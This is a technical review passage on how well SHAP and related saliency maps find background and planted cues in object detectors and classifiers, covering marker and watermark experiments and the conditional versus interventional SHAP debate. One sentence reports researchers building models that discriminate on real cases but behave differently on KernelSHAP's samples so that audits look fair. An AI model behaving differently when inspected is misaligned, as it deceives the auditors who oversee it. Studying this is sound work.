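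DetDSHAP runs the detector on the photograph and stores the internal activations. It keeps only the candidate boxes whose overlap with the target is at least 0.7 and sets the rest to zero. If there are several classes, it also sets the objectness and the target's class score to 1 in the boxes it keeps. It then passes contributions back layer by layer. Hogan and Aouf had to adapt DeepSHAP's rules for YOLOv5 in two ways. DeepSHAP divides the change in a component's output by the change in its input, which becomes unstable when the input hardly changes. They use the ordinary derivative there instead. They also added a rule for the last layers, where the network outputs corrections to the position of a box and a negative correction is as informative as a positive one. They do not report whether the values still add up to the detection's score after these changes.

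The target can again be a predicted box, a ground-truth box or any other box the developer chooses. The 0.7 overlap cutoff may be a problem for missed objects, because if no candidate box overlaps the target that much, every starting value is zero and the map is blank. D-RISE's score would still respond to a poor match.

Hogan and Aouf drew a polygon around all the pixels above a cutoff and computed its IoU with the object's outline, using whichever cutoff gave the best result. They did not measure attribution shares. On their own driving data, an older method based on layer-wise relevance propagation scored higher overall than DetDSHAP, but its score dropped sharply for low-confidence detections, while DetDSHAP's held up better. They see this as an advantage of DetDSHAP, because explanations matter most when the detector is unsure. That is reasonable if the detector still relies on the object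 when its confidence is low. If its confidence is low because it found little evidence on the object, a faithful map might well highlight other parts of the image.

Their second test used the contributions that DetDSHAP assigns to the network's internal filters, not the positions of objects. They repeatedly removed the filters with the smallest contributions and retrained the network briefly after each round. On the driving data, they cut YOLOv5s from 7.0 to 1.3 million parameters, and its mean average precision fell only from 70.7 to 68.8. On COCO, cutting YOLOv5m from 21.2 to 6.5 million parameters reduced its mean average precision from 44.1 to 39.1. When they chose the filters by layer-wise relevance propagation, accuracy dropped much sooner.

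The DetDSHAP paper concludes that the method "accurately allocates causal information". The comparison supports the claim that DetDSHAP ranks filters better than the older method. But a network can recover from losing useful filters when it is retrained, and a method that ranks filters well can still map the pixels incorrectly.

### When using the background is right

Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) found the opposite of what BSED's shares suggest and considered it a defect. For *Natural Adversarial Objects*, they collected 7,934 unaltered photographs on which EfficientDet-D7, a strong detector, had made confident mistakes, such as labelling a shark "airplane". The detector's mean average precision was 53.4 on COCO and 13.6 on this collection.

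To find out why, they used integrated gradients, a method that adds up how strongly the score responds to each pixel as the image changes gradually from a reference image to the photograph. They applied it to a smaller version of the same detector on 1,000 random images. For most classes, more than half of the attribution fell inside the predicted box.

This result does not necessarily contradict BSED's 0.244, because Lau and colleagues explained only the class score, not the position of the box, and used a different detector and attribution method. They do not mention rescaling the maps, and neither they nor Kuroki and Yamasaki give area shares, so the two figures can't be compared.

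Lau and colleagues also replaced backgrounds. They used another detector, Mask R-CNN, to cut out the most confidently detected object in each image, then pasted it onto six scenes, including a forest, a road and the sea floor. The probability of the object's class changed little on average. Zlotnikov and colleagues, by contrast, found that five detectors missed far more objects after a change of background. One likely reason for the difference is that an object detected with high confidence can lose some probability and still be clearly detected, while a doubtful one is missed.

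Lau and colleagues conclude that detectors make too little use of context. In the case of the underwater object labelled "airplane", the water was evidence against the label. Suppose the visible shape is four times as likely for an aeroplane as for a shark, and an underwater scene is 100 times as likely around a shark as around an aeroplane. If the two objects are equally common and shape and scene are independent clues, the object is 25 times as likely to be a shark. A detector that used only the shape would choose aeroplane. A detector trained on COCO could hardly have learned to use the water, because COCO has no category for fish and contains few underwater photographs.

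A location test would not catch this kind of mistake, because the attribution can fall on the object even when the label is wrong. When a ceiling fan was labelled "airplane", most of the attribution was on its blades. Lau and colleagues shuffled patches inside the box around a shark labelled "airplane", and the label stayed the same even when the shark's shape was barely recognisable. This suggests that the detector was relying on texture and small parts. A better detector might have had a lower share of its attribution on the shark, because the water would have counted against "airplane". When the share is calculated from absolute values, that negative attribution adds to the total and reduces the shark's share.

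Using the background is therefore not an error in itself. It helps if the object and background also appear together where the detector will be used, and if the detector can still find the object without its usual background. A sink nearly always has a tap, so a detector that uses the tap to find the sink will rarely be wrong, but one that relies on grass to find cows may miss a cow standing somewhere else.

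Sometimes saliency falls on the "background" only because annotators left part of the object outside the box. Petsiuk and colleagues averaged the maps of all detections in each COCO category after cropping and resizing them to a common frame. The average map for sinks was bright above the box, which made them realise that annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink. Averaging is a good way to find systematic use of context, because random noise cancels out over many detections but the signal from a tap that is always in the same place remains. It works less well for context with no fixed position, such as the water around a boat or the road around a car.

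### Cost and the choice of test images

D-RISE uses 5,000 masked copies of each image, which can be reused for every detection in it. This took Petsiuk and colleagues about 70 seconds per image with YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN. BSED uses 24,000 copies. At 174 seconds per image, BSED would take 238 days to map one detection in each of the 118,287 images in COCO's training set on a single processor of the kind Kuroki and Yamasaki used. Even in its simplest form, VX-CODE needs 2,080 runs for a single detection on an 8 by 8 grid. Faster hardware helps, but researchers usually test a few hundred or a thousand images, and the results depend on which ones they choose.

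Yamauchi and colleagues computed their location scores only for detections with a class score above 0.7 and an overlap of more than 0.8 with the ground-truth box. This restriction makes sense for comparing methods, but a test of the detector that used it would leave out missed objects, misplaced boxes and low-confidence detections, the cases where a misleading background is most likely to have harmed detection.

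A random sample avoids this problem. With 300 random images, the measured proportion that pass a threshold will be within about 6 percentage points of the true proportion 95% of the time, which is enough to tell a detector that usually passes from one that usually fails. Rare failures are harder to find. If a detector relies on the background in 1% of images, a random sample of 100 will include none of those images 37% of the time. If a detector is suspected of relying on a particular correlation, such as boats with water, it is better to also sample photographs of boats out of water, such as boats on trailers, and report those results separately.

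## Does SHAP find a cue that experimenters planted?

To test whether a SHAP map is right, experimenters plant a cue, such as a coloured dot, in the training images of one class. They check without a saliency map that the trained model depends on the cue, then see whether the attribution falls on it. A random sample of ordinary photographs can show only where SHAP maps usually point, because nobody knows what the model relied on in those photographs. If a method misses a planted cue that the model plainly depends on, there is little reason to trust it to find unknown ones.

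In 2020, Petsiuk and colleagues added dots to the COCO photographs, on the top left corner of every fire hydrant's box and the top right corner of every stop sign's box, and trained the detector YOLOv3 on the result. On unmarked photographs, its average precision was 11% lower for hydrants and 13% lower for stop signs, and no lower for other classes. So the detector depended on the dots to some degree, though it could usually detect the objects without them. When they moved a dot away from a hydrant, YOLOv3 detected a second hydrant where there was only background, and the D-RISE map for this false detection highlighted the dot. In another photograph, the map for a real stop sign did not highlight the dot, but the map for a blue sign misclassified as a stop sign did. These are single images, and Petsiuk and colleagues did not count how often the maps highlighted the dot.

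### A marker on every car

Hogan (2025) ran a similar test with KernelSHAP in the doctoral thesis *Explainable AI for object detection from autonomous vehicles*, this time counting the results. The images came from VisDrone, a collection of drone photographs of Chinese cities in which most of the annotated boxes are smaller than 50 by 50 pixels. Hogan put a marker at the centre of every box labelled "car" and left vans, buses and other classes unmarked, then trained a YOLOv5 detector on the marked images and a control detector of the same design on the originals.

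The detector trained with markers reached a lower loss than the control on its own training images, but its loss diverged on unmarked validation images, as would be expected if it had come to depend on the marker. Counting how many cars lost their label when the marker disappeared would have measured that dependence directly.

To make a map, Hogan enlarges the target box by 50% and divides the area inside it into superpixels. KernelSHAP then hides random sets of superpixels behind the average colour of the image and scores each copy much as D-RISE does. The quantitative tests used a random tenth of the VisDrone test images. In the pointing game, the highest point of the map had to hit one of three targets:

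| Target | Detector | Hits |
|--|--|--|
| Ground-truth box | Control | 75% |
| Predicted box | Control | 98% |
| Marker (cars only) | Trained with markers | 92% |

The 75% figure mostly reflects the detector's behavior. Hogan gives three reasons for the misses: the detector found objects that the annotators had overlooked, it drew its boxes differently, or it used context outside the box. If both figures for the control come from the same maps, the highest point was outside the predicted box in only 2% of them, so at least 23% peaked inside the predicted box but outside any matching ground-truth box. This suggests that the predicted object locations differed from the annotated ones.

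Hogan also applied a stricter test to the marker. It counts a hit if the superpixel with the highest SHAP value has an IoU with the marker above a cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.5, the hit rate was 70% for medium and large boxes and 52% for boxes less than 27 pixels across.

The result of this test depends on the superpixels as well as on SHAP. Suppose the marker covers 25 pixels and lies within a superpixel of 55 pixels. Even if SHAP correctly gives that superpixel the highest value, the IoU is only 25/55, or 0.45, which counts as a miss. Since the highest point hit the marker in 92% of cases, many of the misses probably come from superpixels that fit the marker badly. That would also explain why small boxes did worse, because a marker of a few pixels is hard to isolate. The cause makes little difference to a developer, since a map that highlights half of a tiny car does not show that the cue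 is a dot on its roof.

### Missing and misplaced markers

Hogan also removed and moved the marker in individual images. In one image with the marker present, both detectors found the car. The map for the detector trained with markers showed a high positive value (dark red) on the marker. In the control's map, the positive values were spread over the car, especially the front bumper and the roof, and the marker had a slightly negative value.

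Without the marker, the detector trained with markers labelled the same car "van". Hogan made a map for the correct label, using the ground-truth box as the target. The map highlighted the place where the marker would have been, and Hogan concludes that the missing marker caused the wrong label. This is probably right, but SHAP can't test it directly, because it compares the pixels at the centre of the car with a patch of average colour, and neither contains the marker. A negative value there means that plain bodywork counts against "car" more than the patch does, but one has to know about the marker to see why.

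A misplaced marker is easier to interpret. When Hogan put one on a bus, the detector classified the bus as a car. The map for the label "bus" had positive values on the front and roof of the bus and a strongly negative value on the marker. Covering the marker is a meaningful test here because it restores the kind of image in which the detector had recognised the bus. A developer who didn't know about the marker could have found the fault from this map. An attribution share that counted only positive values would not have revealed the fault, because the marker's value was negative.

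### Always-visible background

Hogan hid only regions inside the enlarged box when running KernelSHAP. Hogan left out distant regions because they seemed unlikely to matter and would have required many more superpixels, which makes the estimates slower and noisier. But if a detector relied on something farther away, such as the layout of a road junction, the map would not show it.

The restriction also changes the values inside the box. In the two-region example, a classifier gave "car" a score of 0.9 for the whole photograph and 0.3 for the background alone, and SHAP gave the car 69% of the attribution. If the background always stays visible, the car is the only region that receives attribution, so it gets the full difference between 0.9 and 0.3 and its share rises to 100%. The background's contribution is then included in the constant $\phi_0$, which no heat map shows.

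The chance level for the predicted box is also much higher than the size of the cars suggests. A box of 50 by 50 pixels covers about 0.24% of a drone photograph of 1360 by 765 pixels, but KernelSHAP searched only an enlarged version of the box. If Hogan enlarged both the width and the height by 50%, the original box covers 1/1.5², or 44%, of the searched area, so a point picked at random in that area would hit it 44% of the time. If the 50% refers to the area, the chance level is 67%. The 98% is well above both figures, but it is little evidence of whether the detector used the wider scene.

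### A cue inside the box

The marker was at the centre of the car's box, so a location test could not have detected the fault. A detector that relied only on the marker would get a map with 100% of its attribution inside the box and would pass at any threshold. The control might well score lower than this faulty detector, because its map could correctly place some attribution on the shadow beside a car. Hogan's test works only because it compares the map with the marker's position, which a developer checking an ordinary detector does not have.

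A detector can also learn a cue that nobody planted. If most taxis in the training images have the same advertisement on the door, the detector can learn the advertisement instead of the taxi, and its attribution will still lie on the taxi.

A marker on the edge of the box is only partly better. If a dot like those of Petsiuk and colleagues is centred on a corner, a quarter of it lies inside the box. A detector that used only the dot would then have about 25% of its attribution inside the box, which fails a threshold of 80% but passes one of 10%. Yamauchi and colleagues put their marker just outside the box, where a location test could in principle detect it. A test of how well SHAP detects a background correlation should use markers at several distances from the object and a method that searches the whole image.

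Another problem with placing the marker at the centre is that maps for detectors, especially those for the YOLO family, tend to peak at the centre of the object. Hogan notes this in discussing a different test, and explains that the centre matters for placing the box. A map that always peaked there would hit the marker every time, whether or not the detector used it. The control's map for one marked car is evidence against this explanation, because the marker had a slightly negative value. But the 92% comes only from the detector trained with markers. Running the control on the same marked cars and counting how often its maps peaked on the marker would have given a false alarm rate for comparison.

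### The Wrapping Game

Hogan developed the Wrapping Game because the pointing game uses only one point of the map. The Wrapping Game, which Hogan and Aouf used to test DetDSHAP, compares a polygon around the pixels with the strongest attributions with the object's outline. The polygon is the convex hull of these pixels, the smallest polygon without dents that contains them all. The score is the highest average IoU at any attribution cutoff.

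Hogan reports results separately for confident and doubtful detections because a detector's mistakes can lower any map's score. DetDSHAP scored 0.75 for detections with confidence above 0.95 and 0.27 for those with confidence between 0.30 and 0.35.

KernelSHAP scored about the same on YOLOv5 as on Faster R-CNN, and on YOLOv5 even its lowest score was better than Grad-CAM's. Part of this lead may come from the restricted search area, which keeps all of the attribution near the object. KernelSHAP's scores jumped up and down as the cutoff changed. Hogan attributes this to the superpixels, since a whole group of pixels enters or leaves the polygon at once.

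The Wrapping Game gives higher scores to maps that span the whole object, so a method that correctly finds a small planted cue would score poorly. If a detector relies entirely on a marker that covers 5% of a car, a perfect map of the marker gets an IoU of 0.05. A map with only four specks, one at each corner of a rectangular car, gets nearly 1 because the polygon drawn around them fills in the area between. Hogan used other driving data for the Wrapping Game because VisDrone has no object outlines.

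### Forcing a network to need the cue

A planted cue is a valid standard for judging an attribution method only if the network uses it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on synthetic images whose labels depended on an object at the centre and others at the edge. The network classified every training image correctly, but further tests showed that it used only the objects at the edge. Comparing attributions with the intended cue would therefore have penalised a method that correctly gave the central object no importance.

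In most planted-cue experiments, the network can also use the object itself, so nobody knows how much attribution the cue should get. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*. They took photographs of two similar bird species and replaced the labels with the results of coin flips, so that nothing in the photographs predicted the label. They then altered only the photographs with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark. A network that ignored the watermark could only guess. With 200 test photographs, the probability of guessing at least 190 correctly is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using the watermark.

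Besides watermarks, Zhou and colleagues tried blurring the edges of the photograph, darkening its centre, shifting the colours in a vertical stripe and adding noise to a stripe. They trained 100 networks and kept the 70% that were more than 95% accurate. The region they count as correct includes every place where an alteration could occur, because a network can also use the absence of a watermark as evidence for the negative label. Almost all of the attribution should fall in this region.

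None of the five attribution methods did this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. The attribution was therefore about three times as dense inside the region as outside, but almost a third of it lay on pixels unrelated to the label. Zhou and colleagues used Gradient SHAP, which works from gradients instead of hiding parts of the image, and summed absolute values, so some of this third may be noise.

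They also checked whether the attribution changed as it should:

- As a network learns to use the alteration, its accuracy rises and the attribution on the alteration should rise with it. SHAP showed this clearly for watermarks. For the other alterations the trend was weak or noisy.
- The attribution should not depend on how visible the alteration is, as long as the network relies on it equally. SHAP gave more attribution to watermarks in larger type, so it worked best on the cues that a person would be most likely to notice anyway.
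- If the original labels are partly kept, the bird becomes useful again and the alteration should get less attribution. SHAP followed this trend for watermarks but not for the other alterations.

For the last test, Zhou and colleagues calculated how much the alteration should get. Let $r$ be the probability that a photograph keeps its original label, and suppose that the network is always right. Its accuracy is 0.5 with no information, 1 with the alteration alone, at most $r$ with the bird alone, and 1 with both. The Shapley formula for two players gives the alteration at least

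$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1-0.5)+(1-r)\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.5-r)$$

out of a total of 0.5, or a share of at least $1.5-r$. If 80% of the labels are kept, the alteration should get at least 70%. This divides up the accuracy over a whole set of photographs, whereas a SHAP map divides up the score for one photograph, so a map that misses the target is not necessarily wrong. The direction of the trend is better evidence than the exact level.

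Most of the saliency methods detected the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects watermarks and defaults to the negative label when there are none. Methods that hide parts of the image also have trouble with absence because they can cover a watermark but can't create one. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in a language model by comparing SHAP values for the model's internal features with the effects of changing those features directly. The attributions located inserted sentiment much better than chance but failed to locate deletions.

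Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before using a saliency method on a real model. The developer first trains a network that has to use a known cue, then checks that the method finds it. The watermark results suggest also testing faint and diffuse cues, since a method can find watermarks but miss blur.

### A network built by hand

Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand instead of training it. Given an image with patches of several colours on a plain background, the network names the colour that covers the most pixels. It detects each colour, counts its pixels and turns the counts into probabilities. Every red pixel raises the probability of "red" equally, and every blue pixel lowers it because the probabilities have to add up to 1. So the experimenters know where the attributions should fall and what sign each one should have.

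DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often got the sign wrong. It passed the test when Zhang and colleagues ignored the signs, and failed when they scored positive and negative attributions separately. It gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels that had the same colour and the same effect on the output. DeepSHAP produced a similar mixture of signs on the foreground object in a photograph when applied to a trained network, but the correct signs are unknown in that case.

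This affects which of the three ways to compute an attribution share is best. If DeepSHAP's signs are unreliable, a share based on positive values alone, or on signed sums, may be mostly an artefact. Absolute values are safer, but they add up noise and hide cases like the marker on the bus, where the sign is informative. The result concerns DeepSHAP, so KernelSHAP's signs may be more reliable.

These methods can be sensitive to the fill colour. On the same network, occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records the drop in the score, failed the test with a black fill but passed with the true background colour, a grey so dark that few people could tell it from black. KernelSHAP also covers regions, so it may have the same weakness. However, a hand-built network responds to exact colours, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully resemble a trained one.

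### False alarms

A test should check that the map highlights a cue when the model uses it and not when the model ignores it. Clark and colleagues designed their 2026 study to compare these cases. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark, in the second, half of each did, and in the third, none did. The maps highlighted watermarks even for networks trained on photographs without them.

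The watermark influenced the first group of networks. Their AUC, the probability of ranking a random dog above a random cat, was 0.92 on photographs with the same link between watermark and class as in training, and 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was equally common in both classes. The networks trained with the watermark equally common in both classes had an AUC of 0.89 on both sets of photographs.

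The maps hardly reflected this difference. In all three groups, the watermark's area received about twice the image's average attribution when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. For Gradient SHAP, the presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 63% of the variation in that area's attribution. Whether the network had learned the watermark as a clue or as a meaningless mark explained 2%. The watermark received the most attribution in the maps for networks trained without watermarks.

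Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour coding, so that 0 was the brightest value and 1 the darkest, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate, but Gradient SHAP now gave the watermark less attribution than the same area without it. This makes sense if the reference image is all zeros, because Gradient SHAP multiplies the gradient by the difference between the photograph and the reference. Reversing the coding changes zero from black to white, so a bright watermark differs much less from the reference than before.

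These results fit better with those of Zhou and colleagues than they first appear to. In the bird experiment, the watermark was the only useful evidence, and its attribution rose as the network learned to use it. In the cat and dog experiment, the watermark was one clue among many, and its brightness affected the attribution much more than its role in the classification did. Gradient SHAP evidently responds to the network's reliance on a cue, but the response can be too small to see next to the effect of a bright, sharp-edged mark. KernelSHAP is less vulnerable to this effect because it gives a value of zero to any region that never changes the score, however conspicuous the region is. Testing whether this is enough in practice would require an experiment like Clark and colleagues' with KernelSHAP on superpixels.

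In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) had earlier found false alarms with four gradient methods, not including SHAP. They defined a network's reliance on a cue as how often adding the cue made the network choose the target class, among images that lacked the cue and that the network had not already assigned to that class. They called a network spurious if this happened in more than 85% of cases and normal if it happened in less than 10% for every cue tested.

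They then compared each map with an ideal one that marks only the cue, using a similarity index on which 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. For dog breeds with a text tag as the cue, the results were:

| Method | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|--|--|--|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
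| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With plain gradients, the maps resembled a perfect picture of the tag more closely for the network that ignored the tag than for the one that used it. Someone who saw only the maps in the left column would conclude that all four methods work. On X-rays of hands and knees, the gap between the networks was generally wider, but the maps of normal networks still partly resembled the tag.

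### Cues that nobody is looking for

In all these tests the experimenters knew where to look, but Adebayo and colleagues were mainly interested in engineers who don't. In their example, a network relies on a hospital tag to detect arthritis in knee X-rays, and the engineer doesn't know that the tag matters.

If none of the engineer's images has a tag, the maps are of little help. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from spurious and normal networks on such images. With three of the four methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which they class as weak, so the maps did differ. But an engineer has no normal network to compare with, and a difference between maps would not reveal a tag that isn't in the image. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing maps for images that contain the suspected cue, and for the class that goes with it, but an engineer can only do this after suspecting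 a cue. Their background blur was even harder to show reliably with any of the four methods, even when the testers knew about it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew about possible false cues and others did not. Among those who did not know, the median answer for the spurious network was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people more cautious, but their median answer was still neutral. Knowing about the cues did not lower the SmoothGrad median further. The only median below 3 came from participants who knew about the cues and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies.

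Later studies are somewhat more encouraging. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare explanations of any kind on cues the tester doesn't know about, and argues that some of these explanations may be effective. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) measured how well people could predict a model's answers after studying explanations of it. For a biased model, Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad improved people's predictions significantly. On ImageNet, where the task was to understand a model's failures, no attribution method helped. The two user studies measured different things, since someone can learn to predict a biased model's answers and still not object to its use.

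Another approach is to search the whole image collection for cues instead of reading maps one at a time. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) does this after planting timestamps in images of the digestive tract and brightness changes in chest X-rays. One of its techniques groups images by which of the network's internal features were relevant to the prediction, so images with the same odd evidence can end up together. A person then inspects a few groups instead of thousands of heat maps and need not know the cue in advance, but must still recognise that a group is odd. Internal features may also help reveal a change in brightness, which has no location for a heat map to highlight. Petsiuk and colleagues clustered D-RISE maps for ordinary COCO photographs and found no suspicious group, which could mean that there was no such cue or that clustering did not reveal it.

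## When can a correct SHAP map mislead about what the model needs?

Even without the errors in these experiments, when every SHAP value is exact and has the right sign, each value is still an average over many partly hidden copies of the photograph. A reader often can't tell from the average alone whether the object is enough for the prediction, or whether the model needs the object at all.

### Either region or both

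Take two classifiers whose score for "car" is always 0 or 1. Classifier A gives 1 if the car or the road is visible, and classifier B gives 1 only if both are visible.

| Visible regions | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|--|--|--|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Car only | 1 | 0 |
| Road only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In A, the region that comes first adds 1 and the second adds nothing, while in B only the second adds 1. Each region comes first in half of the orders, so the car and the road each have a SHAP value of 0.5 in both classifiers. The maps are identical, and the car's attribution share is 50%. But hiding the road leaves A's output at 1 and reduces B's to 0.

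Classifiers A and B differ in the interaction between the two regions, which is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for A and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for B. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) describes a negative interaction as redundancy and a positive one as complementarity. A third classifier that adds 0.5 for each visible region would have the same map but an interaction of 0.

With two regions, the car's SHAP value $\phi$ and the interaction $I$ together determine how far the car suffices and how much the model needs it. Showing the car alone raises the score by $\phi - I/2$, and hiding the car from the whole photograph lowers the score by $\phi + I/2$. The SHAP value is the average of these two amounts.

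If the interaction is unknown, the car's attribution share gives only a range for the score of the car alone. Suppose the score is 0 for the fill, 1 for the whole photograph and never outside this range. An 80% share then means that the car alone scores between 0.6 and 1, while a 50% share allows any score from 0 to 1.

Even these limits fail when there are more regions. Suppose the car is divided into nine regions and the road is a single region. SHAP assigns 0.1 to each region if the classifier needs all ten, and also if it needs only one of them, no matter which. In both cases the car's share is 90%, which passes a threshold of 80%. But the first classifier scores 0 when only the car is visible, and the second still scores 1 when the whole car is hidden.

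These classifiers are extreme, but real networks contain similar logic. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) cites a proof that any network's scores on masked copies of an image equal a sum of "and" and "or" terms. It also cites evidence that only a few of these terms have a large effect in most networks. SHAP splits each term of either kind equally among the regions in it.

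A mixture of the two can also produce a fairly large share. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes a beetle that grows long wings only at certain temperatures, and only if it has at least one of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to explain its long wings by the temperature, because neither mutation is necessary. If long wings count as 1 and normal wings as 0, SHAP gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. A classifier that needs a boat and either water or sky would get the same numbers, so the boat's share would be 67% even though the boat alone scores 0.

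### The limits of interaction values

The interactions could be published along with the map, but a 14 by 14 grid has 19,110 pairs of squares. The interaction of two squares also depends on which others are visible, so each published value is again an average. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) shows that these averages can cancel out, using the example of a model that outputs 1 when at least a certain number of inputs are present.

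If a classifier outputs 1 when at least two of three regions are visible and 0 otherwise, each region has a SHAP value of 1/3. Any two regions complement each other when the third is hidden (+1) and are redundant when it is visible (−1), so the average interaction of every pair is 0. A second classifier that adds 1/3 for each visible region has the same SHAP values and average interactions. But when one region is hidden, the first classifier still outputs 1, while the second outputs 2/3.

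The Shapley-Taylor index has a different limitation. It cannot distinguish the classifier that needs two of the three regions from one that needs all three, because it gives every pair 1/3 and every single region 0 in both cases.

For the location test, treating the whole object as one region takes much less computation than calculating every pair. One can run the model on two extra copies of the image, one with only the object visible and one with only the background visible. The two scores measure how far each suffices under the chosen fill. For finer combinations, a search that adds patches in groups, as VX-CODE does, is more suitable than a SHAP map.

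### A background that always accompanies the object

Redundancy can come from the data instead of the model. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two features that are always equal and a model that uses only one of them. Similarly, suppose half of a set of photographs show a car on a road and the other half show neither. A classifier outputs 1 if there is a car and 0 otherwise, ignoring the road. Its average score over all the photographs is 0.5, so the SHAP values for a photograph with a car must add up to 0.5.

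Conditional SHAP replaces hidden parts with content that fits the visible parts. If only the road is visible, every matching photograph has a car in it, so the average score is 1. The road therefore adds 0.5 when it is revealed before the car and nothing when it is revealed after. Averaging these two contributions gives the road a SHAP value of 0.25, half of the total, although the classifier ignores it.

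Interventional SHAP fills in the hidden parts of an image with samples from all photographs, regardless of which parts are visible. Showing only the road leaves the average score at 0.5, so the road gets a SHAP value of 0 and the car gets 0.5. Calculating these values requires the classifier to score cars without roads and roads without cars, which never occur in the data.

The same calculation for three other classifiers shows what each version can detect. Each cell gives the car's SHAP value and then the road's:

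| Classifier | Conditional | Interventional |
|--|--|--|
| Uses only the car | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.50 / 0 |
| Uses only the road | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0 / 0.50 |
| Needs either one | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| Needs both | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 |

Each photograph in the data gets the same score from all four classifiers. Conditional SHAP uses only such photographs, so it can't distinguish between the classifiers. One classifier uses only the road, which is the fault a location test should find, yet conditional SHAP puts half of its attribution on the car. Interventional SHAP exposes this fault, but it still needs the interaction value to distinguish the "either one" classifier (−0.5) from the "both" classifier (+0.5).

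The choice of fill raises the same problem. A flat fill works like interventional SHAP and produces copies such as a car surrounded by black. For vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024) avoids the fill by making the network's attention skip the hidden patches.

Inpainting is closer to conditional SHAP. If the generative model paints a road under every visible car, a classifier that uses only the road keeps its high score when the real road is hidden. SHAP then credits the car for the road that the generative model added. But a generative model that only extends the surroundings would replace a hidden car with empty road rather than another car, and the map would fall somewhere between the two versions of SHAP. Anyone who uses inpainting for a location test should therefore check the inpainted copies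 as well as the map.

### The dispute over conditional and interventional SHAP

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version on causal grounds. Cars and roads often appear together in the world, but only the pixel values cause the classifier's output, and anyone can set those values independently. To measure the effect of some pixels, one should therefore set them and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, which gives the interventional average. Computing this average requires no knowledge of how cars and roads are related in the world.

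They also tested both versions on linear models, taking the correct attribution to be a feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean. The interventional values were closer. But for a linear model, the exact interventional value equals this quantity by definition, so the experiment illustrates their position more than it supports it.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) raise a practical objection to conditional SHAP in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten features. Conditional SHAP gave nonzero values to the other seven. Such values could lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that a model uses a feature it must not use.

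They also point out that conditional SHAP fails when the data are sparse. If no other example shares any of the feature values, the first feature revealed already identifies the example, and every feature gets the same value. Hardly any two photographs match exactly in any grid square, so conditional SHAP calculated directly from a collection of photographs would give nearly every square the same value, whatever the classifier had learned. The attribution share would then be close to the area share. A usable version therefore needs a second model of which image content tends to occur together, and errors in that model affect the map.

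Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace absent features with values from one chosen baseline, as a fixed fill does. They prove that this is the only method with a certain set of properties, but acknowledge that on images it mixes black pixels with pixels from the photograph.

Supporters of conditional SHAP object to these mixtures. *shapr* (2025), a software paper on conditional Shapley values, argues that a model's output on combinations it never saw in training has little practical relevance, and that the interventional version misleads when features depend strongly on each other. *InstaSHAP* (2025) objects that the interventional version overemphasises the model's algebra at the expense of the data's statistics. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) reports the more formal argument that only the conditional version is consistent with the standard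 axioms of probability.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* calls the choice a catch-22. It cites researchers who built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on KernelSHAP's artificial samples, which makes the explanations look fair. Conditional values avoid such samples, but they depend on how many redundant features one counts. Suppose a kerb always accompanies the car and the road. If it counts as a third region, each region gets 1/6, and the car's share of the total falls from 50% to 33% although the classifier still uses only the car.

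Researchers still disagree about whether to use conditional or interventional Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, whereas Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) write in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that people mainly use the interventional version in practice. The conditional version measures how much a region reveals about the score, including through what usually accompanies that region. The interventional version is better for testing background correlations, because the aim there is to find out what the model will do when car and road no longer appear together. Its weakness is that it relies on strange copies of the image, which are less strange if the backgrounds come from real photographs than if they are black.

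Neither version can predict what a retrained network will rely on. If the car and the road are equally good evidence for the label, the network may rely on the car after one training run and on the road after another. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when correlated features have equal effects, any model that ranks one above the other has an equally accurate counterpart with the opposite ranking. The paper also finds that switching to conditional or interventional SHAP does not help. A map for one network is therefore weak evidence about what another network trained on the same photographs relies on.

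### Questions that SHAP values cannot settle

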